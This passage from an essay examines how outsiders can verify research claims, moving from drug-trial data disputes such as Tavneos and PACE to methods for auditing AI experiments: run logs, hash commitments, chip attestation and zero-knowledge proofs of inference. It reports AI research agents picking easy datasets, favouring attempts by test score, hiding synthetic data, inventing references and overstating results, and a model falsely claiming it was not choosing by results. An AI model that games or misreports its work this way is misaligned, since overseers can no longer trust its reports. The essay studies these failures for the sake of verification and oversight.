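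Access platforms make requests more predictable. Yale University's YODA Project and Vivli, a non-profit archive, both offer patient-level data from company trials. An applicant submits a research plan and signs an agreement not to identify patients, then usually analyses the data on a secure system that doesn't allow downloads. Yale decides on requests for Johnson & Johnson's data, so the company can't turn away its critics. Most applicants to the platforms want to answer a new question, such as which patients benefit most, and few ask to verify the original paper. The availability of data on a platform is therefore weak evidence that anyone has checked it.

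Publicly funded trials need checking too. The US government paid for STAR\*D, the most influential study of what to try when a first antidepressant fails. Xu, Kim and colleagues report in *Restoring STAR\*D* (2025) that the trial's major publications departed from the planned analysis, and that earlier reanalyses had found lower remission rates than those publications did.

### What regulators can see

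A drug regulator can demand evidence that a journal can only request. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives patient-level data with an application, and its statisticians rerun the main analyses and try their own. It publishes its reviewers' reports on approved drugs but keeps the patient-level data confidential. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has traditionally relied on the company's analyses, although it began a pilot with patient-level data in 2022. It does, however, publish clinical study reports. It started doing so routinely in 2016, suspended most publication in 2018 when Brexit forced it to leave London, and resumed in 2023.

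Other health bodies repeated the claim that Tamiflu reduced complications, but because of the FDA's checking, the American label stated that the drug had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial infections.

The agency's files also let outsiders measure how misleading the published literature was. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's records of 74 trials with the journal literature. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were unpublished, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and only three were published as negative or questionable. As a result, 94 percent of the trials in the published literature appeared positive, compared with 51 percent of all 74 trials in the FDA's assessment.

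This still happens. In *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative*, Kennedy describes spending over 200 hours on FDA documents, trial documents and legal filings about Auvelity, a newer antidepressant. Kennedy found that a trial the FDA had judged negative had been published in a leading psychiatry journal as a clear success.

But a regulator can check only the data it receives, as the FDA discovered with Tavneos (avacopan), a drug for a rare disease that inflames the blood vessels. Its developer, ChemoCentryx, tested it in a single main trial of 331 patients. The plan was sound. A committee that didn't know which drug each patient had received would decide whether the patient was in remission. The company would then lock the database, reveal the treatments and run the analysis. The committee's rules allowed no more changes after that.

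FDA's *Proposal to Withdraw Marketing Approval; Notice of Opportunity for a Hearing* (2026) describes what happened instead. The company locked the database on November 5, 2019, and the first analysis failed, with a p-value of 0.1025. Company staff who could now see which treatment each patient had received picked nine patients whose outcomes they wanted judged again. Five patients on Tavneos, about 3 percent of those who had received the drug, changed from "not in sustained remission" to "sustained remission". On November 20, the company locked the database a second time, reran the analysis, got a p-value of 0.0132 and submitted only that result.

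Rerunning the analysis on the submitted data couldn't have exposed this, because the new outcomes were already in the file and would have produced 0.0132 again. In December 2020, the FDA asked when the company had finalised its documents and revealed the treatments, to make sure nobody had chosen the analysis after seeing the results. The company mentioned only the lock on November 20 in its answer. The FDA approved the drug in October 2021, although its primary review team had recommended against it.

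The first analysis came to light in May 2025, in an expert report for shareholders who were suing ChemoCentryx for securities fraud. When the FDA demanded an explanation, Amgen, which had bought ChemoCentryx by then, confirmed the main facts but maintained that the new judgements were appropriate corrections. The court dismissed the shareholders' case that August without addressing the allegation.

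In June 2026, the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the trial's paper at the request of two of its academic authors (The Jerusalem Post, *FDA findings lead to medical journal paper retraction*). The EU withdrew the drug's authorisation in August (Kansteiner, 2026, *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol*). Amgen is contesting the FDA's proposal, citing more than 70 studies of the drug in ordinary use and a new blinded assessment of the trial's outcomes that it paid the Duke Clinical Research Institute to carry out (Amgen, 2026).

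Amgen could be right that the drug works, and some of the nine original judgements may have been mistaken. The FDA accepts that one involved a data-entry error. But the staff looked for mistakes only after an unwelcome result, and they knew which corrections would improve it. Blinding the committee doesn't solve this problem if someone who has seen the results chooses which cases it reconsiders.

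### PACE and the case against release

Companies and researchers have serious reasons for withholding data, and the dispute over the PACE trial tested several of them. This publicly funded British trial compared treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome in 641 patients. In 2013, its investigators reported that 22 percent of patients had recovered after cognitive behavioural therapy or gradually increasing exercise, compared with 7 percent after medical care alone.

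The investigators had loosened their definition of recovery during the study. The original plan required a score of at least 85 out of 100 on a questionnaire about physical function, but the paper required only 60. Patients could enter the trial with a score of 65, so someone could get worse and still meet that part of the definition.

In 2014, a patient named Alem Matthees used Britain's freedom of information law to request the data needed to apply the original definition. Queen Mary University of London refused, arguing that someone might identify the patients, that release would break their trust and discourage people from joining future trials, and that hostile activists would misuse the data. The Information Commissioner ordered the university to release the data, and in August 2016 its appeal was rejected by a tribunal, which accepted that the data were anonymous and found the claims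 about activists greatly exaggerated.

*Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome* (Wilshire et al., 2018) reanalysed the data and found low recovery rates in every group, with no significant differences between them. The investigators replied that they had changed the definition of recovery before analysing the outcomes, and that the stricter version was no more valid. They may be right about the timing, but the critics had the better case on recovery, because a definition that a patient can partly meet by getting worse is hard to defend. The trial's smaller average improvements in fatigue and physical function are a separate question, and the reanalysis did not eliminate them.

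Privacy is the best general argument against releasing the data. Removing names isn't always enough, because a rare disease, an age and a hospital may together identify a patient. This risk is a good reason for the controls that YODA and Vivli use, but not for refusing everyone access, and it hardly applies to the plan, the statistical code or the totals for each group.

Companies also argue that study reports contain trade secrets. Some do contain them, such as details of how to manufacture a drug. But a company that decides for itself what counts as a secret can remove whatever it finds embarrassing. In January 2020, the EU's highest court rejected a drug company's argument that study reports should be presumed confidential, so a company has to explain how releasing a particular passage would harm it. That rule seems fair, and the 107 flu reports suggest that companies can disclose a lot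 without serious harm.

Fear of hostile reanalysis is more reasonable than campaigners for open data sometimes admit. A critic can try forty analyses and publish the most damaging one, just as a company can try forty methods and publish the best. As with companies, the remedy is for reanalysts to register a plan before they open the data, publish their code and disclose who pays them. The original team should also get to reply. Excluding hostile people would be a mistake, because few others will spend 1,000 hours reading forms by remote access.

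### What would carry over to AI experiments

An AI company could adopt much of this voluntarily. It could publish the equivalent of a clinical study report with each finding, including the original plan, every change to it and results for every outcome. It could also deposit the graded answers with an outside archive that decides who may see them. In the citation experiment, privacy would rarely be a problem if the company wrote the test questions itself, but it would be if they came from users. The company might worry about competitors training models on the answers, but 2,000 answers about citations wouldn't help them much.

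Journals can also obtain data without a new law. An editor can require the data before accepting the paper instead of relying on a promise to share them later. If the data are confidential, the editor can ask for proof that the archive has them and that a named outsider has opened the files.

Making sure the deposit is complete is harder. A company that shares data voluntarily can choose which experiments to share, and outsiders may never hear about the rest. Turner and colleagues could count the missing antidepressant trials only because drug companies had to register them with the FDA. AI companies don't generally need a regulator's approval before they use a new training method or publish a finding about it, so no agency has a similar list. An effective law would require companies to report to a regulator every experiment that bears on a claim they make, including the failures.

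Forcing someone to answer questions also takes legal power. The FDA could demand Amgen's internal records because Amgen wanted to keep selling the drug, and the shareholders' expert had access to company documents through a lawsuit. An AI company that sells shares to the public can face the same kind of lawsuit, but only over findings that matter to investors. Freedom of information law helped Matthees because Queen Mary is a public authority, but it wouldn't give anyone a right to a private company's data.

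A contract can help with this. Before accepting a paper, an editor could ask the company to state in writing how many times anyone had calculated the main result, with the date, data version and answer for each calculation. The company could still lie, but a former employee or a later lawsuit could expose such a specific lie, and the agreement could require retraction if that happened. For Tavneos, an honest reply would have listed two analyses, fifteen days apart, with p-values of 0.1025 and 0.0132.

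## Asking for the records of an automated run, and proof that they are genuine

In a drug trial, a list of every time someone calculated the main result depends on people's memories and honesty. An automated pipeline can log each analysis as the computer runs it, so an editor can ask an AI company for much fuller records than drug companies usually have. The editor also has to check whether the records are genuine, because a company that invents a result can also invent a matching log.

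### What to request

For the experiment on invented citations, a full request would cover eight things:

| Record | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| Every prompt, including standing instructions | Someone told the pipeline which result to find |
| Exact model version and settings | The company tested a different model from the one it names |
| Code for training and analysis | The method in the paper is not the method that ran |
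| Every run, including crashed and discarded ones | The published result is the best of forty |
| Human interventions | A person had the idea, fixed the bug or stopped the bad runs |
| Test questions, and how the company chose them | The pipeline used an easy subset, or trained on the questions |
| Raw outputs | Answers are missing, duplicated or misgraded |
| Scoring script, with any AI grader's instructions | Refusals count as true answers |

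Records of human interventions are the hardest to obtain. If a manager suggests another dataset in conversation, the log will show only that somebody changed a file name. The company should also sign a statement about who intervened and when. It may have a contractual right to remove parts of the records before an outsider sees them, so the outsider should ask it to mark every removal.

Reviewers should give most weight to the commands, timestamps and outputs, which record what the pipeline did. A model's notes about why it did something are only its own account and may be wrong. GPT-6-Luna, for example, wrote that it was not choosing based on results while it was doing so.

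### How much the logs help

The best evidence that logs are worth requesting comes from Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that can plan experiments, run them and write the paper. They invented a task to make sure that neither system had seen the answers in training. The systems had to develop methods for deciding whether a string of coloured shapes obeyed a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles".

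One of the four pitfalls they looked for was choosing easy tests. Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets, whose names gave no hint of their difficulty. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty and took the first four on the list in 82 percent of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices evenly until it could see the best previous score on each dataset. Then the share of its choices from the easiest group rose from 18 to 47 percent.

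Another pitfall was peeking at the test answers. The researchers secretly flipped 20 or 30 percent of the test labels, so a method that had learned the true rule should have scored about 80 or 70 percent. A much higher score would have suggested cheating. Neither system peeked, but both sometimes tested on only part of the data or on data they had made up. In one run, Agent Laboratory wrote in its log that synthetic data would make the work faster, but it didn't disclose in its paper that the data were synthetic.

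The researchers also checked whether the systems reported only the more favorable of two equally good measures. They found no sign of this, though the systems chose arbitrarily, depending on which measure the instructions listed first.

The most serious problem was selection by test score. Each system has a mechanism that selects which of its attempts to write up as a paper. The researchers took five attempts, ranked from best to worst, and reversed only their test scores, so that the attempt with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. Both mechanisms systematically favoured attempts with high test scores even when the other results were weak, which means the problem of undisclosed attempts is built into the software.

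Finally, the researchers asked a language model to judge whether projects contained these flaws. It was right 51 percent of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74 percent of the time when also given the logs and code. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flaws it found with the share of its reported flaws that were real, rose from 0.48 to 0.75.

An auditor that is wrong a quarter of the time can't replace a careful person, though newer models may do better. But the improvement is large. It arose because the flaws were in steps that the papers did not describe, which should also be true of closed pipelines. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code for AI-generated research, which seems right. One of their tests would be harder to repeat on a closed pipeline, because it involved feeding altered scores into the selection mechanism, which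 only the pipeline's owner could do.

Stronger models also write misleading reports. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, but both overstated their results in their write-ups.

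Google researchers Meng and Pfister (2026) have tried to prevent this in *Science One Framework* by making a pipeline attach evidence to each claim as it writes. They call the principle a chain of evidence. Every reference, number, method description and conclusion must link to a specific source, such as a line in a log, that supports it. A verifier rewrites claims that go beyond their evidence.

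They also built an audit with four checks, and applied it to 75 AI-written papers:

- It reruns the code and compares the score with the one in the paper.
- It inspects the code for cheating, such as reading the answer file.
- It looks up every reference.
- It compares the method section with the code.

In the worst of the competing systems, 21 percent of the references did not exist. Some papers described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" when the code was a simple fixed rule. Google's system had no invented references and all its scores matched, but Google designed both the system and the audit. Anyone can look up a reference, but rerunning the code of a closed pipeline requires access to its model and data. Even when a reported score can be traced to a genuine log entry, that entry could come from the luckiest of forty runs.

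### A-Lab's 41 materials

A-Lab shows what outsiders can do with genuine raw data. It is a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that mixes and heats powders to make inorganic compounds, with software choosing the recipes. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) introduced it in the *Nature* paper *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. According to Chemistry World, the lab attempted 58 compounds in 17 days, and the team reported making 41 new ones, a success rate of 71 percent.

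A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter off the atoms in a powder and produce a pattern of peaks, and software searches for the crystal structure that best fits the pattern. This can go wrong when two elements could either alternate in a regular order or occupy the same positions at random. The two patterns are nearly the same, except that the ordered structure usually adds a few small peaks. Software that considers only the ordered structure may report a new compound when the powder is a known disordered one.

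Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, saw "very serious problems" in the paper soon after it appeared. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton reanalysed the published patterns with colleagues. They concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials, and that about two-thirds of its reported successes were probably known compounds with disordered structures.

The A-Lab team has since corrected the paper. In the *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report reanalysing the patterns by hand. They removed one compound because it had mistakenly been included in the software's training data. Of the other 40, they confirmed 36 and found 4 inconclusive. They also explained that "new" meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily to science. The paper's original title was *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, and the journal's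 current version replaces "novel" with "inorganic".

So the claim of novelty didn't hold up, but the claim that the robot could make most of its targets largely did, according to its makers and the reviewers who assessed their new analysis. The critics' objection about disorder extends beyond the four inconclusive cases, so the two sides still disagree. The critics could make their case without visiting Berkeley because the team had published the patterns as well as the software's interpretation of them. Nobody accused the team of faking the patterns, but an editor dealing with a company that has billions of dollars at stake may also want protection against fakery.

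### Fingerprints for the log

A hash function is a program that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which is 64 characters long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. So a company can publish a log's fingerprint today and the log itself next year, and anyone can check that the log hasn't changed in between.

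A fingerprint alone does not hide a file's contents if outsiders can guess them. Suppose a company publishes the fingerprint of a file that contains only an error rate, such as "9.0 percent". An outsider could compute the fingerprints of all 1,001 rates from 0.0 to 100.0 and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before fingerprinting it and keeping the string secret until it reveals the result. The fingerprint is then a commitment that hides the contents and keeps the company from changing them undetected.

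The pipeline should copy the fingerprint of each log entry into the next entry before fingerprinting that entry in turn. If someone later deletes an entry, every fingerprint after it will be wrong. The company then needs to publish only the latest fingerprint, perhaps once a day, to make later changes to anything logged up to that point detectable. This costs almost nothing, and editors could reasonably expect it from any company that plans to publish its results.

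The company has to publish fingerprints of the log from the first day of the experiment. If it waits until the end, it can edit the log and then publish a valid fingerprint of the edited version. It could also commit to many different plans and reveal only the one that fits the results, so an outside registry should count the commitments as well as store them. Fingerprints can't show whether an entry was false when the pipeline logged it.

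### Chips that sign their work

Hardware attestation addresses false entries by having the chip itself report which program it ran. It works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key inside the chip and publishes the information needed to check its signatures.
2. When the machine starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of the software that it loads.
3. The checker sends the chip a new random number, so that the company can't reuse an old reply.
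4. The chip signs the number together with the fingerprint. The program can have its output signed in the same way.
5. The checker verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program the company promised to run.

The fifth step is useful only if someone trustworthy has read the program. Otherwise the checker knows that the company ran a program with a certain fingerprint, but not whether that program grades answers fairly.

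The main advantage of attestation is speed, since the chip does its ordinary work and adds a signature, but outsiders have to trust the chip. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation shifts trust to the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. It also works only on certain chips. In a closed pipeline, the company being checked has physical control of the machine and can open it and attach probes, which is much harder to defend against than a remote attack.

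A company could instead sign its logs with its own key. Song dismisses such receipts because the signer is the party whose cheating the checker wants to detect. Their one use is to stop the company from later denying that it supplied the log.

### Checking a calculation without seeing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it, such as a model's weights. Whoever checks the proof doesn't have to trust a chip.

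It might seem that checking a calculation must take as long as doing it. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a language model, is a good counterexample. Suppose a company multiplies a matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by a matrix B, with rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). It reports a matrix C with rows (4, 10) and (10, 20). A checker picks two random numbers, say 3 and 7, and multiplies B by them:

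2×3 + 0×7 = 6 and 1×3 + 5×7 = 38.

Multiplying A by those two results gives 82 and 170. Multiplying C by 3 and 7 gives the same two numbers, so C passes. If the company had reported 11 instead of 10 in the top row of C, the first number would have been 89. For matrices with a thousand rows, this check takes about three million multiplications, while the school method takes a billion.

A company that knew the random numbers in advance could invent a wrong C that passed, so it has to commit to all the numbers in its calculation before it learns the random ones. In practice, software computes the random numbers from the fingerprint of that commitment, so the company can't predict them and no checker needs to be present. To keep the weights secret, the company mixes its committed numbers with random ones before answering, in a way that still lets a checker test the equations.

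*JSTprove* (2025) lists three properties that a zero-knowledge proof system needs. Completeness means that an honest company can always convince the checker of a true statement. Soundness means that a dishonest company has only a negligible chance of passing off a false one. Zero knowledge means that the checker learns only that the statement is true.

The idea of using these proofs to check AI companies' results predates the current systems. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed proving a private model's outputs on a whole test set and packaging the proofs into a certificate for its score. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no back-and-forth with the checker. The obstacle was that generating a proof often took at least a thousand times as much work as the original calculation.

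### FlashProve

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that makes such proofs practical for much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the aim as letting a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it.

*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) explains that the system works in two phases. The provider first publishes a commitment to the exact weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Then, for each request, the provider generates a proof that the committed weights produced the reply. It can do this after the user has received the reply.

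Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token (a word or part of a word). A single H100, a common AI chip, processed about 110 tokens per second. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that each proof is about 19 megabytes and that an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds.

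Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. That test used a small desktop machine, so better hardware explains some of the improvement.

A single proof covers less than the headlines suggest. A Chinese article, *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), gives the details of the technical report. In the main test, each request had a window of 1,024 tokens, and the proof showed only that the first token after the prompt was the committed model's highest-scoring choice. The speed of 110 tokens per second therefore includes the prompt. In another test, the researchers checked every token of the reply, which took no measurably longer. Counting only those reply tokens, the speed was about 39 per second.

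The reported overhead of 70 to 95 times compares FlashProve's GPU time with the time that ordinary software spends reading the prompt. Writing a reply usually takes more GPU time per token than reading a prompt, so the overhead for a long answer would probably be a smaller multiple.

FlashProve's proofs are for a version of the model that does its arithmetic in whole numbers, while companies normally serve models that use rounded decimals. The two versions can produce different words when two candidate words have nearly equal scores. Song considers this a fundamental flaw for a commercial service, because an honest provider will sometimes be unable to prove its real answer. It matters less for an experiment, since the company can run the entire test on the whole-number version and disclose this.

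Song proposes an alternative that leaves the normal model unchanged and checks random samples of its calculations. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds of GPU time. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make proving take about 6.6 times as much computation.

The computation FlashProve requires would be manageable for the citation experiment. If the company's models were about the size of Maverick and each question and answer fitted into 1,024 tokens, FlashProve would take about 223 seconds per batch of 24 requests, so one H100 could prove all 2,000 answers in a little over five hours. The proofs would fill about 38 gigabytes, and checking them one after another would take under ten hours. FlashProve could then verify that a particular model gave these 2,000 answers,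 roughly as Lean verifies a theorem.

Requiring every token to be the model's highest-scoring choice would also make it harder for the company to cheat by choosing among replies. If the outside party fixes the exact wording of each question, then each question has only one provable answer, so the company can't ask twenty times and keep the reply with the fewest invented citations. Random sampling would make this possible again, and Song states that FlashProve-Next's guarantees don't cover repeated tries of this kind.

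Most research runs are far too long for FlashProve, because an agent that works for hours may read and write millions of tokens. Constantin quotes Anthropic's description of the work as "intermediate progress". The team used Lean to prove that its protocol is sound, but Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. Somebody has to compare them by hand, as mathematicians have to compare a Lean statement with the theorem in the paper.

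### Proofs of training

A FlashProve proof would show that the company's second model gave certain answers, but not that the company had trained it with the new method. The company could have trained it on the test questions instead. Ruling that out requires a proof of how the model was trained, and such proofs are much less advanced. Existing zero-knowledge systems mostly cover running finished models or fine-tuning a small part of a model. Some researchers have tried linking a finished model to an approved dataset without proving each training step, which takes less computation but shows less.

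The main obstacle is the computing time a proof takes. If proving a training run had the same overhead as FlashProve, proving a run that took a cluster of chips one month would take the same cluster another six to eight years.

Spot checks take less computing than repeating the whole run. The company saves a copy of the model at regular intervals during training and commits to each copy when it is saved. A checker later picks some intervals at random, and the company repeats them under supervision, starting from the saved copies. Suppose there are 1,000 intervals and the company cheated in 100 of them. Repeating 30 would catch it about 96 percent of the time. But if the company added the test questions to the training data in only one interval, 30 repeats would catch it only 3 percent of the time. Repeated training also rarely matches the original exactly, because chips can add numbers in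 a different order, so the checker has to allow small differences, which could hide small changes.

The outside party can rule out training on the test questions with much less work by drawing the questions after the company has committed to both models. However, this doesn't show which training method produced the better model.

### Runs that nobody logged

The table shows which kinds of cheating each technique could expose, assuming that it works as designed.

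| What the company does | Early fingerprints | Attested chip | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits an answer after logging it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writes an answer by hand and credits the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Swaps in another model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trains the model differently from the description | No | Yes, if training also used attested chips | Not yet for large models |
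| Chooses questions that favour its method | No | No | No |
| Never logs a run | No | No | No |

The last two rows describe the most likely problems in a company that isn't committing outright fraud. A proof can show that the company ran the experiment as described, but not that the questions were representative or that the old model had a well-written prompt.

Proofs can, however, show that a company put in a minimum amount of effort. 孙 mentions one use that Anthropic has in mind, in which a company proves that a model used at least a million tokens examining a piece of code and found no flaw. Such a proof would make the company's report more credible, though a model given a bad prompt may still miss flaws after a million tokens.

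Showing that a company did nothing else is much harder. 孙 points out that regulators could use proofs to confirm that a company's chips had served users, but not that the company had trained no other model in the meantime. Similarly, a company that tried forty methods in an experiment can supply valid proofs for the most successful one without disclosing the other thirty-nine.

As with a register of runs, an outsider would need to compare the records with the total computing time. Suppose a cluster's meter shows 10,000 GPU-hours during the project and the logged runs account for 8,000. If one training run takes 50 hours, the missing 2,000 hours are enough for forty unlogged runs. The company may have a good explanation, such as idle time or another team's work, and the outsider can ask for records of that too. But the comparison works only if the company can't tamper with the meter and didn't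 rent machines somewhere else.

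## Working with data that a company owns

A company can invite outsiders to work with its data and co-author the paper, instead of sending them its records. Readers are usually reassured to see professors' names beside the company's, but in the worst recent case the professors had not seen the raw data.

### Surgisphere

On May 22, 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of about 96,000 Covid-19 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents. Many doctors were trying the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine against the virus, but patients in the study who took them were more likely to die. The World Health Organization responded by pausing recruitment to the hydroxychloroquine arm of its trial, according to CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study*. The hospital records came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the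 paper's four authors.

Other scientists soon noticed that the paper's numbers didn't match public figures. The paper reported 73 deaths in Australian hospitals by April 21, when the whole country had recorded only 67 Covid-19 deaths. Surgisphere said it had filed an Asian hospital under Australia by mistake.

The other three authors then commissioned an audit to find out where the records came from (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020, *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*). Surgisphere wouldn't give the auditors the full dataset or its client contracts, saying this would violate its agreements with clients, and the auditors withdrew (ContagionLive, *Surgisphere’s Hydroxychloroquine Data Under Intense Scrutiny*). On June 4, 13 days after publication, the three authors retracted the paper. Another Surgisphere study, in the *New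 England Journal of Medicine*, was retracted by its authors the same day. A third, posted online without peer review, had already led several Latin American countries to use the drug ivermectin more widely, according to MyJoyOnline.

Several safeguards had failed before that:

- The academic co-authors had not worked with the raw data, so their names added prestige but no verification.
- The journal's reviewers read a manuscript and its tables. They could have noticed that patients on different continents had suspiciously similar rates of smoking and obesity, but they couldn't have opened a patient's file.
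- An ethics committee might have asked how the company got the records, but the paper treated the research as exempt from ethics review.
- The audit was a good idea, but nobody had made the company agree to it before publication.

The huge sample didn't help either. It made chance an unlikely explanation for the result, but it couldn't show that the patients existed.

*The Lancet* changed its rules that September. More than one author must now have accessed and verified the data, and when academics work with a company, one of those authors must be an academic. For studies of large datasets, the editors also look for a reviewer who knows the kind of data involved. These rules would have stopped the Surgisphere paper if the authors had answered honestly. But an academic could open an invented spreadsheet, find that the totals add up, and report having verified the data.

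A better test is to trace a random sample of records back to their source. If a tenth of the hospitals in a database never supplied any data, phoning 20 hospitals at random would expose at least one of them about 88 percent of the time. Surgisphere kept its hospitals' names confidential, so even its co-authors couldn't run this test.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008, Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate what share of American doctor visits were for flu-like illness. Anyone could check these estimates against the official figures that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a week or two later.

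Lazer, Kennedy, King and Vespignani (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that Google's flu estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. A simple projection from old CDC data had about a third less error than Google's estimates. Combining the two had about half the error of Google's estimates alone, so the searches did contain some information.

Outsiders had much more trouble finding out why the estimates were bad. Google had picked 45 search terms from 50 million candidates because they best fitted 1,152 past data points. With so many candidates, some terms will match the flu season by luck, or because they concern something else that happens in winter, such as school basketball. Outsiders could have looked for such matches if they had a list of the terms, but Google never published one. Lazer and his co-authors suspected that Google had disguised the few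 examples it gave, since they didn't seem to track flu closely.

Google's search engine was also changing. In 2011 it began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes could have increased searches about flu even if no more people had it. This explanation is plausible, but only Google had the records to test it. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

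If an AI company publishes predictions before an independent body publishes the answers, outsiders can score the predictions without access to the model. This works only when somebody else is counting the same thing, and no public agency counts, for example, the citations that a company's unreleased model invents.

### The 2020 election studies

In early 2020, Meta (then called Facebook) let outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. *New model for industry-academic partnerships* describes an earlier arrangement, Social Science One, in which Facebook supplied data in a form meant to protect privacy, eight charitable foundations paid for the research, and an independent group of academics ran the project. For the 2020 study, Meta paid for the research itself, and its staff worked with 17 outside academics.

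The political scientist Michael Wagner had the unusual job of watching them do it. Over three years Wagner spent more than 500 hours in the project's meetings and conducted 41 interviews with members of both teams. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner described who controlled what:

| Part of the work | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
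| Design of the studies, registered in advance | The academics, though Meta ruled out inventing new features to test |
| Access to users' raw data | Meta's researchers only |
| Checks on the analysis | The academics, who read code and watched runs on a shared screen |
| Interpretation and wording | The academics, who led every paper |
| Veto | Meta, on privacy and legal grounds |
| Money | Meta paid for the studies, but the academics took no pay |

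The Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram* overstates the academics' access when it says Meta gave them "no-strings-attached access" to its data, because they never had the raw data on their own computers. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says the academics had full operational and intellectual independence. They did decide how to interpret the results, but they needed Meta's staff to open the data, which is hard to reconcile with full operational independence.

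Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but didn't think other companies should copy the arrangement. Wagner said the academics had "independence by permission". Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* quotes Wagner's harsher conclusion that such independence "is not independent at all".

Two of Wagner's examples support that criticism better than the slogan does. One team wanted data on who follows whom, and Meta refused to provide it for individual users. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that Meta could have provided network data. Meta's staff had different kinds of network data for another paper in the same project. This may have been a misunderstanding, but former employees had told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer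 more. Outsiders can't ask precise questions about data they don't know exist.

The other example is the order of the papers. Meta's researchers suggested finishing the experiments first, having told Wagner that these were the least likely to find large effects. The advice was reasonable, because the experiments were also the quickest to analyse. But the first four papers, published in July 2023, led to many headlines suggesting that Facebook wasn't to blame for polarisation. Nick Clegg, then a Meta executive, encouraged that reading in a statement that Wagner and the journal *Science* both thought went beyond the evidence.

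### The feed that changed during the experiment

For one of those four papers, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while the other users kept Facebook's normal feed, which an algorithm orders. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platform and saw more untrustworthy content. The share of such content was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed.

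But Meta had changed the algorithm during the experiment. After the election it introduced 63 emergency measures, partly to make false claims of voter fraud less visible. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the original paper didn't report these measures. Using another dataset from Meta, they found that the share of news views on Facebook that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent around the time of the changes.

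The period of possible impact began on November 3 and covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the measures cut untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24 percent on those days, then without them the feed would have had roughly 32 percent less of it than the chronological feed, instead of 40.9 percent less. The true correction could be larger or smaller, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and false claims may have surged after the election.

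Guess and colleagues had written that their results might have been different with another ranking system. This caveat was accurate, but a reader would have taken it to be about a hypothetical algorithm. They published a reply in *Science* alongside the criticism. The emergency measures weren't secret, since Facebook had publicly said that it was changing its feed, but according to Courthouse News, Wagner told the editor of *Science* that the researchers hadn't discussed the subject widely.

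In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, two members of the project, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), reject the broader accusation that the academics let Meta control how they coded their variables. Their critics answer in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that Meta's control over data collection was a problem anyway, and that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. The critics are right about data collection, because the academics could have controlled every variable in the analysis and still not have known what the control group was seeing.

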